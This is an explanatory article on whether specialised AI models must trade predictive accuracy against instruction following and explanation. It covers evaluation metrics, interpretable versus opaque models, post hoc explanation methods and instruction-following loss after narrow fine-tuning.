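# Predictive accuracy, instruction following and explanation in specialised AI models

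## What accuracy, instruction following and explanation mean, and how each is measured

A specialised model is an AI model trained, or trained further, for one domain or family of tasks, such as reading X-rays or predicting how a drug behaves in the body. Developers judge it first by its predictive accuracy, meaning how well its answers match the facts. Users often also want the answer in a particular form (instruction following) or want to know why the model gave it (explanation). Researchers have reported cases in which models trained for accuracy became worse at one or both, and they disagree about how far this can be avoided.

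A chemist who wants to know whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, the layer that keeps most drugs out of the brain, can ask a language model (a model that produces text). The chemist gives the model the molecule's structure as a string of letters and symbols and asks it to choose between "(A) does not cross" and "(B) crosses". Google's *Model documentation* prescribes this format for TxGemma, a family of language models for drug discovery. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) put such a question to the version built for prediction, and it answered "(B)". On a test set of 406 molecules, this version scores 0.908 on questions of this kind, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then asked which properties help a molecule cross, telling the model not to answer with (A) or (B), and it produced a sensible sentence. When they asked whether this particular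 molecule had those properties and repeated the instruction, the model answered "(B)" again. It had neither followed the instruction nor given a reason, but these failures have no bearing on whether "(B)" was correct.

### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

In the narrow sense, accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of six molecules will cross the barrier. The three that cross get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the three that don't cross get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the chemist counts any probability above 0.5 as a prediction that the molecule crosses, the model is right about four of the six, an accuracy of 67 percent.

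That figure depends on the cut-off, and it can be high even for a useless model. If 90 molecules in 100 do not cross, a model that always answers "does not cross" is 90 percent accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The six molecules make nine pairs of a crosser and a non-crosser, and the model orders all but one correctly (it puts 0.4 below 0.6), so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of 0.5. The curve plots true positives against false positives, and Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, describe it as the usual way to compare a medical model with physicians.

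If all six probabilities are halved, the order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but every molecule falls below 0.5 and accuracy drops to 50 percent. Halving has worsened the model's calibration, which is the agreement between its predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives many molecules a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent of them should cross. Six molecules allow only a crude check, but the original probabilities average 0.52, close to the half that cross, while the halved ones average 0.26. A chemist can tolerate bad calibration when picking the ten best candidates out of a thousand, but not when deciding whether a single molecule is worth an expensive experiment.

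### Instruction following

Instruction following means doing what the request says, including keeping to its limits on format, length, language and content. Much of this is hard to score, since two readers may disagree about whether a reply has a funny tone. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* by using only instructions that a simple program can check. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction, such as writing a minimum number of words, using no commas, or putting the whole output in JSON (a standard data format).

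Even instructions that a program can check are sometimes scored wrongly. If a reply must end with a fixed phrase and puts that phrase in bold, a program that looks for an exact match will fail it. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks the reply with its formatting marks, first line or last line removed, and passes it if any version complies. This is sometimes too lenient, because a reply that exceeds its word limit may pass once a line is removed.

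Most requests carry several constraints, and there are two ways to add them up. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, define both for MathIF, a test that attaches checkable constraints to mathematics problems. Let I₁ be 1 if the reply meets the first constraint and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the others up to Iₙ. Then, for one request:

hard accuracy = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ

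soft accuracy = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

If a chemist asks for a reply under 50 words, in lower case and without commas, and the model meets two of the three constraints, hard accuracy is 0 and soft accuracy is 0.67. IFEval uses nearly the same two measures, called prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. The two can differ widely. A model that independently meets each constraint 90% of the time has a soft accuracy of 0.9 for any number of constraints, but its hard accuracy with three constraints is only 0.73.

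Both scores are still in use, sometimes with extra conditions. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives a reply zero if it is in the wrong language or makes no sense, however many explicit instructions it follows. None of these scores depends on whether the content is true, so a reply can get the chemistry wrong and still receive full marks. Fu and colleagues count correct solutions separately.

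### What people mean by an explanation

The word "explanation" covers at least three things. The first is an interpretable model, whose workings a person can read and check. A chemist might use a scorecard that gives a molecule points for low weight and for dissolving well in fat, and predicts "crosses" above a certain total. Adding up the points both produces the prediction and explains it. The second is a post hoc explanation, which comes from a separate method applied after the prediction, usually because nobody can read the model. It is often a heat map marking the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most.

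A rationale is an explanation that a language model writes for its own answer. When Wang and colleagues gave the blood-brain question to the conversational version of TxGemma, it answered "(B)". It wrote several paragraphs about the molecule's weight, solubility in fat and lack of charge only after they asked for its reasoning. Those paragraphs came after the answer, so they cannot have produced it, though the model may have used the same learned chemistry for both. Some specialised models cannot write a rationale at all. A decision model, for example, returns only a probability for each permitted answer.

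Any explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check the explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that actually led to the answer. These last two are the standard definitions, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as convincingness regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

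An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model answers "(B)" whenever a molecule contains chlorine, because such molecules usually crossed the barrier in its training data. When asked why, it writes that the molecule is small, uncharged and soluble in fat. This rationale is legible, and it is plausible because chemists know that these properties help a molecule cross. It may also be true of the molecule. It is still unfaithful, because the model would have given the same answer for a large, charged molecule that contained chlorine. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. The explanation "It contains chlorine" would be legible and faithful, but most chemists would find it a poor reason. A printout of every multiplication inside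 the model would be faithful but impossible to follow.

Readers can rate an explanation's legibility and plausibility, but not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Better decisions by people who see an explanation don't prove that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

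Tests of faithfulness therefore change the input or the model and check whether the answer or explanation changes too. A common test deletes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, to see whether the answer changes. In the chlorine case, replacing the chlorine with another atom would flip the answer but giving the molecule a charge would not, so the rationale would fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check is useful only if it could refute the explanation. Some methods return the same explanation even after researchers replace the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones, so they explain nothing about the model.

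All these tests are proxies, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks or models. Jacovi and Goldberg treat calling a model "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and recommend measuring how faithful each one is.

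### How training produces these abilities

Language models are usually trained in more than one stage, and the stages reward different things. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and some chemistry in the process. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because its training text contained both patterns.

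Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs requests with answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. For each token of an answer, the training procedure computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.11 when p is 0.9, and the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce it. Fine-tuning on general requests and good replies turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in ordinary chatbots. If every answer in the dataset is "(A)" or "(B)", the model learns to produce "(A)" or "(B)", and the loss does not reward it for keeping any other ability.

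In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of copying given answers, often with long reasoning before the final answer. A program compares the final answer with the known one and returns a reward, say 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. This suits mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. If the program checks only the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward even if the attempt ignores a word limit or reaches the answer by a lucky guess. Some developers also reward the reasoning steps.

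### What counts as a trade-off

If one model predicts more accurately and another follows instructions better, that does not show a trade-off between the two abilities. Suppose model X is right 90 percent of the time and follows 20 percent of its instructions, while model Y is right 85 percent of the time and follows 70 percent. Model Z, trained with the same data and budget, is right 90 percent of the time and follows 75 percent. Z shows that X could have followed more instructions without losing accuracy, and that Y could have done better on both measures.

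For fixed data, model size and computing budget, let A(q) be the highest accuracy a model can reach while scoring at least q on the other quality (obedience, legibility or faithfulness). The curve A(q) is the frontier of attainable combinations. A trade-off exists only where the curve falls as q rises.

We can observe only the models that people have built, not the frontier itself. A single model like Z is enough to refute a supposed trade-off over the range it covers, but failing to find such a model supports the trade-off only to the extent that the search was thorough. For example, in *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned small instruction-tuned models on new facts and measured what the models learned and lost. Standard fine-tuning raised scores on questions about the new facts by 15.2 points and lowered scores on general tests by 28.1 points. A method that also trained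 each model to stay close to its own earlier answers to general requests raised the former by 15.5 points and lowered the latter by 2.4. Most of the loss under standard fine-tuning therefore came from the training method rather than from learning the facts. Rueda and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. They identify a few systems that are both accurate and explainable, and conclude that the tension may not be inherent.

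A low score also does not show whether training destroyed an ability or never supplied it. Forgetting is a decline in a model's earlier abilities after further training, so showing it requires a score from before that training. In tests by Shi and colleagues, SmolLM3-3B, a small model that already followed instructions, fell from 71 to 9 percent on IFEval after standard fine-tuning on biomedical facts. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, barely changed across their models, so forgetting can be selective. The cause is less clear for TxGemma. Wang and colleagues describe the ability to give reasons as lost in the predictive version, probably through forgetting, but they built that version from base models, which may never have had much of that ability. The remedy depends on the cause, because developers can protect an ability during fine-tuning only if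 the model already has it, and otherwise have to teach it.

The same loss can be stated in percentage points or relative to the starting score, and the two figures can differ widely. In the MathIF tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 59.76 percent of the problems without added constraints and 36.43 percent with them, a fall of 23 percentage points, or 39 percent in relative terms. Fu and colleagues use both kinds of figure. Relative losses in AUROC can also mislead, because guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0. A drop from 0.90 to 0.81 is a relative loss of 10 percent, but it removes more than a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing.

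## Whether an accurate model has to be opaque

The oldest version of the trade-off concerns the type of model a developer chooses. Many researchers have held that a model simple enough for a person to read must predict worse than one nobody can read. Breiman (2001) gave this view its best-known form in an essay on two cultures of statistical modelling. Statisticians in one culture assume a simple equation for how the data arose and estimate its parameters. Statisticians in the other, which Breiman favoured, treat the source of the data as partly unknowable and accept any procedure that predicts well. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma", after the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable.

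Much of Breiman's evidence came from decision trees and random forests. A decision tree is a series of questions ("Is the patient over 65?") that ends in a prediction, and it is easy to follow. A random forest consists of perhaps a hundred trees, each built with some randomness, and its prediction is the majority vote. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten datasets he compared. The error rate fell from 5.9 to 2.9 percent on breast cancer data and from 12.4 to 3.4 percent on a letter-recognition task, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent on diabetes data. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model, a position that the philosopher Alex London later defended for medicine.

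In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated the same idea with a chart when it invited proposals for its explainable AI programme. The chart shows learning methods becoming less accurate as they become more explainable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart is not based on data and has no units on its axes. She adds that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep neural network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

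The claim assumes that the readable models in the comparison are the best of their kind, that accuracy on a fixed test set carries over to real use, and that what holds for one type of data holds for others. Breiman's advice also assumes that people can find out afterwards how an opaque model works.

### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

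Their reason came from a less accurate model made of if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had been keeping them alive.

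The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma variable, but they worried about similar patterns they could not see. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could correct it by changing one number.

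Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 variables, with a generalised additive model (GAM). A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so if risk rises with age, it must rise as much between 20 and 30 as between 70 and 80. A GAM replaces each fixed number with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

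Here x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve fitted to the data. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, that scale is usually the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

In the pneumonia model the baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If everything else contributes nothing, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 30 percent. A doctor could do this whole calculation from printed graphs, because the graphs are the entire model.

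Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which depends on a pair of inputs and can appear as a heat map. One showed that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. They tested the same methods on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 variables and almost 200,000 patients in the training data. The AUROC scores were:

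| Model | Readable | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many small models combined) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs roughly matched or beat the opaque models on both problems. Its small lead on the pneumonia problem may be due to chance, because the test set contains only about 470 deaths. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset. That margin would put them at roughly 0.86, close to the additive model.

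The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, but showed it as a graph. The researchers could set the graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s, because the rule-based model had no rules about either condition. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern without anyone noticing.

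Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUROC slightly, since asthmatics in the test set did die less often, but it would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit. Test accuracy measures how well a model predicts what happened under past treatment, while an admission decision depends on what would happen without that treatment. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under normal care. Better test accuracy therefore does not always mean better decisions, and in this case people noticed the difference only because the model was readable.

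### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

Caruana and colleagues showed that readable models can match opaque ones on two medical problems. Rudin argues that this should be common, starting from an observation by Breiman. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear equation. Breiman pointed out that many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1 percent of the lowest, although they rely on different variables. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He saw it as a reason to distrust simple equations as descriptions of nature.

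Rudin draws a different conclusion from the same fact. Let L(f) be the error of model f, let f* be the best model in a large class, and let ε be a small tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best:

R(ε) = all f with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this set is often large. Many outcomes are noisy, so two patients with identical records may fare differently. Noise makes complex models fit chance patterns in the training data, so they do worse on new cases and analysts have to use simpler classes of models. Within those classes, a larger share of the models perform about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes functions that a simpler function can closely imitate. The simpler function is then nearly as accurate, so it belongs to the set too.

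The argument makes such a model likely without guaranteeing it. It needs noise, and it needs a simple class of models that can come close to the complex one. Nor does it give a way to find the model, which can be computationally hard. The 1984 method that Breiman used builds a tree one question at a time and never reconsiders the whole. Newer methods search for the tree or list of rules that minimises

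share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule stays only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the training cases. One such search produced three rules that predict whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, using only age, sex and the number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, they were as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with over 130 inputs that US courts use. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because it is a trade secret. The result therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but it is weak evidence about complex models in general. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an additive model was just as accurate.

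Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved performance much more. Simple models are also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error. However, the New York result comes from one of her own projects, and no second team worked with opaque models for comparison.

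Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, concede that accuracy almost always falls as a model shrinks, particularly when it becomes extremely small. But they deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they define as obeying whatever constraints make a model easier to understand in its domain. Much of the dispute depends on this definition. A model that must fit on an index card with five whole-number scores will often lose accuracy, but there may be no loss if 56 graphs count as readable, as in the pneumonia model. The frontier A(q), the highest accuracy attainable at readability q, can never rise as q increases, because a stricter requirement only removes candidates. Rudin claims that on noisy data it stays nearly flat until the models become very small.

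The Rashomon effect also limits what a reader learns from a readable model. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that different additive models can predict about equally well even though their curves differ noticeably. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes a model that shows no effect of race because it uses few variables, but whose postcode variable carries the racial bias. The graphs in such a model accurately show how it calculates its predictions, but they can mislead a reader who takes them as a description of the world.

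### Recent comparisons on tables

Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data, where each row is a person or object and each column a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure. Rudin and Carlson (2019) write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that one can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable, but large comparisons support a more moderate claim.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both types of model on the same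 data, covering 430 datasets. Neither type was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows or columns, though their advantage narrowed over the years. Most of these networks were basic, and the review's search ended in November 2024, so it provides little evidence about today's strongest opaque models.

*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark with 51 datasets, includes stronger competing methods. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess, and by "improvability", which is how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, averaged over all datasets. The best method varies by dataset, so even the overall leader has an improvability above zero. The explainable boosting machine in the table below is a modern additive model with pair terms. For illustration, the last column converts the average gap into an AUROC for a dataset where the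 best method scores 0.900.

| Method, after tuning | Readable | Elo | Improvability | Illustrative AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1475 | 7.8% | 0.892 |
| TabM (neural network) | No | 1455 | 7.7% | 0.892 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 1236 | 15.0% | 0.882 |
| Linear model | Yes | 882 | 31.4% | 0.854 |

The Elo gap between CatBoost and the additive model implies that CatBoost wins about four comparisons in five. The typical margin is small, about 0.01 in the illustration, but too consistent to be chance. Linear models fall much further behind, which supports Rudin's complaint that Breiman judged readable models by poor examples.

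The gap has grown since, because the best opaque models have improved. The new leaders are foundation models for tables, which are neural networks pretrained on a very large number of tables. Given a new dataset, they predict the missing answers without further training. On the 38 TabArena datasets that involve classification, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports an improvability of 8.7 percent for its model and 15.2 percent for tuned and combined CatBoost models. On the 13 that involve predicting a number, the figures are 1.6 and 7.3 percent. By September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported 16.3 percent for tuned CatBoost over all 51 datasets, about twice its 2025 figure. If the explainable boosting machine is still as far behind CatBoost as it was in 2025, its errors are now more than a quarter higher than the best method's. *TabAbax* (2026), from November, ranks 99 methods and places a newer foundation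 model, Kumo-Tabular, almost 100 Elo points ahead of TabPFN-3.5.

An average is a poor guide to any particular dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Logistic regression was 0.015 behind XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on one dataset and 0.616 behind on another. XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to base its predictions on features that people can name, was slightly ahead of XGBoost on one dataset and between 0.004 and 0.064 behind on the other six.

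The structure of the problem explains part of this variation. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its three switches are up. No single switch or pair of switches helps predict whether the lamp is on, so an additive model with pair terms does no better than chance. A decision tree with eight endings is always right and just as easy to read. Someone who tried only additive models would wrongly conclude that this problem needs an opaque one.

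Trying several readable models takes time. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting numbers. For yes/no outcomes, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do best. Methods that search for small models also took much longer to train. Foundation models may reduce this time. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that takes a dataset and produces the curves of an additive model in one step.

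The accuracy gap between opaque and interpretable models varies so much that developers have to measure it for each problem. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. With noisy medical data in a table, the gap may be negligible, and a hospital could then choose the model its doctors can check.

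### Images and text

Images lack the properties that make tables easy. A single pixel means nothing, and images have little of the noise that Rudin's argument depends on, because the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language. For images, the readable alternatives are therefore neural networks that are constrained in how they reach their answers.

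A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions from concepts that people have named. To identify a bird in a photograph, for example, one part of the model estimates features such as wing colour and beak shape, and another part predicts the species from those estimates alone. A user can read the estimates and correct a wrong one, which changes the prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared the accuracy of these models with that of ordinary networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. With 200 bird species, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5 percent of the photographs. The bottleneck model misclassified 19.9 percent when its two parts were trained together and about 24 percent when they were trained separately. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck model was at least as accurate as the ordinary network. Rudin and colleagues list this work among methods that gain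 interpretability without losing accuracy, although the bottleneck model did lose accuracy on the bird photographs.

The bottleneck also has drawbacks that error rates do not measure. Someone must label the concepts in the training images, and the part of the model that detects them is still an opaque network, so a user can see that the model detected a red wing but not how it did so.

Rudin favours prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, the network might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples. It then predicts the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities. According to Rudin, these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they derive from, though harder to train. Because the similarities determine the prediction, they show how the network actually reached it. But the network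 also learns how to measure similarity, and a person may not be able to tell why it scores two parts as similar.

Readable models work on text only when the task is narrow. A scorecard that gives points to words can catch much spam, but it would score "not bad" as two negative words. No readable model can answer open questions or write a summary the way large language models do. Users of large language models therefore have to rely on explanations that are separate from the model's calculation, which Breiman's advice assumed was possible.

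### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

SHAP, one of the most widely used post hoc methods, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the average patient has a 10 percent risk of death and the model predicts 30 percent for a patient who is old and feverish. Knowing only the age, the model's average prediction would be 15 percent, and knowing only the fever, 22 percent. If age comes first, it adds 5 points and fever adds 15. If fever comes first, it adds 12 and age adds 8. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so age gets 6.5 points and fever 13.5, which together make up the difference of 20. For p inputs, the share of input j is

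φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known.

The shares always add up correctly, but they can give a false picture of the model because one number per input cannot show how the inputs work together. In the lamp example, with all three switches up, a model that has learned the rule predicts "on" with probability 1, while the average prediction is 0.5. SHAP gives each switch a third of the difference, about 0.17. Lowering one switch turns the lamp off, but a reader would naturally infer from these shares that it makes the lamp only slightly less likely to be on.

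With 46 inputs there are about 70 trillion sets to consider, so for many models the software has to estimate the shares from a sample of them. To work out v(S), it must also fill in the inputs it treats as unknown, often with values from other patients. This can create impossible patients, such as a man with a history of pregnancy, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model handles them.

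Other methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. LIME does this for a single prediction by varying the input slightly, recording how the output changes, and fitting a linear model to the results. An imitation can produce the same outputs using different variables. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS did not.

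A basic saliency map is a heat map of an image that highlights the pixels where a slight change would most affect the network's score for a class. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, and they look almost the same. The maps show where the relevant pixels are, but not how the network uses them. Developers who publish only the map for the correct answer can therefore make a network look more sensible than it is.

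Rudin also argues more generally that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, which would then be unnecessary, so every post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. This proves less than she suggests, because a summary can leave things out and still correctly answer a user's question, such as whether the model relies on asthma at all. Rudin discusses a neural network for detecting pneumonia that responded to the word "portable" on X-ray images, a sign of the equipment used and not of disease. She accepts that a post hoc explanation would have been enough to expose this. However, finding one suspicious input is much easier than showing that there are no others, and the possibility of others kept the pneumonia networks of the 1990s out of hospitals.

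## How narrow fine-tuning weakens instruction following

Readable models handle text only when the task is narrow, so developers who want a specialised model for text usually fine-tune a general language model. This extra training can badly weaken the model's existing ability to follow instructions, even when nothing in the training data contradicts following them.

### How short answers change unrelated replies

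Suppose a developer fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model on thousands of biomedical questions, each with a one-sentence answer. Training raises the probability of every token in those answers, which reinforces their style as well as their facts. Each answer opens with the fact, without a greeting or any working, and ends after one sentence with a marker that closes the reply, so the model becomes more likely to start directly and stop early.

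A general shift towards short replies fits the training answers as well as a shift limited to biomedical questions, so the loss does not confine the change to those questions. The model uses the same weights for every request, and no training example shows that a letter or a proof should still be long.

Raising a model's chance of stopping after each sentence from 10 to 90 percent shortens its average reply from ten sentences to about 1.1.

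In one example from their InstructReplay study, Shi and colleagues asked SmolLM3-3B for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote a 155-word letter in lower case. After fine-tuning on biomedical facts, it replied "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This is a reasonable one-line message, but it is not a letter, and the capital P breaks the lower-case rule.

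The full experiment covered three instruction-tuned models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini), each fine-tuned separately on biomedicine and on energy and engineering. The biomedical facts came from articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models had been released. Each domain had 9,600 question-answer pairs for training and 512 test questions about the same facts, worded differently. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general requests averaged about 340. Three other language models graded the test answers, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them found the taught fact in it.

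The fine-tuning that raised SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the biomedical questions from 16 to 37 percent also cut its IFEval score from 71 to 9 percent. The table gives the average change over all six combinations of model and domain.

| Test | What it measures | Change in score (points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instruction following | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
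| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Writing code | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.4 | none written | none written |

The four tests that need a written answer fell by 35 points on average.

### Lost knowledge or a changed habit

A model may score lower after fine-tuning because training erased what it knew, or because it now answers in a way that fails the test. The results point mostly to the second explanation. For MMLU, the researchers took the option to which a model gave the highest probability, out of four, as its answer, so the model did not have to write anything. By this measure, the models knew almost as much as before, though fine-tuning can lower MMLU scores, as it did for TxGemma.

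That comparison is confounded because MMLU differs from the other tests in subject as well as scoring. BIG-Bench Hard gives better evidence, since Shi and colleagues separately counted the answers their scoring program could not read. These rose from 6 to 45 percent of answers, while accuracy among the readable ones fell only from 76 to 64 percent. If the unreadable answers had been right as often as the readable ones, the score would have fallen by about 8 points instead of 36. Most of the loss on this test may therefore come from the form of the answers, but probably not all of it.

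Short replies' failure to meet minimum word counts explains little of the drop in IFEval performance. The pass rate for length constraints fell from 59 to 48 percent, but it fell from 90 to 13 percent for required openings and endings, and from 90 to 35 percent for formats such as sections and lists. The pass rate for punctuation bans fell least, from 90 to 81 percent. This would be expected if the replies had merely become terse, because a single sentence can easily avoid commas but has no room for three titled sections.

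Shi and colleagues also compared 60 models fine-tuned by various methods. Models whose replies stayed closer to their original length tended to lose less accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.84 on three of the tests. Replies that grew much longer failed more often. The change in length is probably one sign of a wider change, because one method kept mathematical solutions at their original length and accuracy still fell by 4.3 points.

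A much smaller dataset can have a similar effect. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on fewer than 900 questions from the game show *Family Feud*. The aim was to match how often people give each short answer, such as "magazines" for something people read besides books. The model stayed coherent on unrelated tasks but lost its ability to write creatively.

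### Replaying the model's own answers

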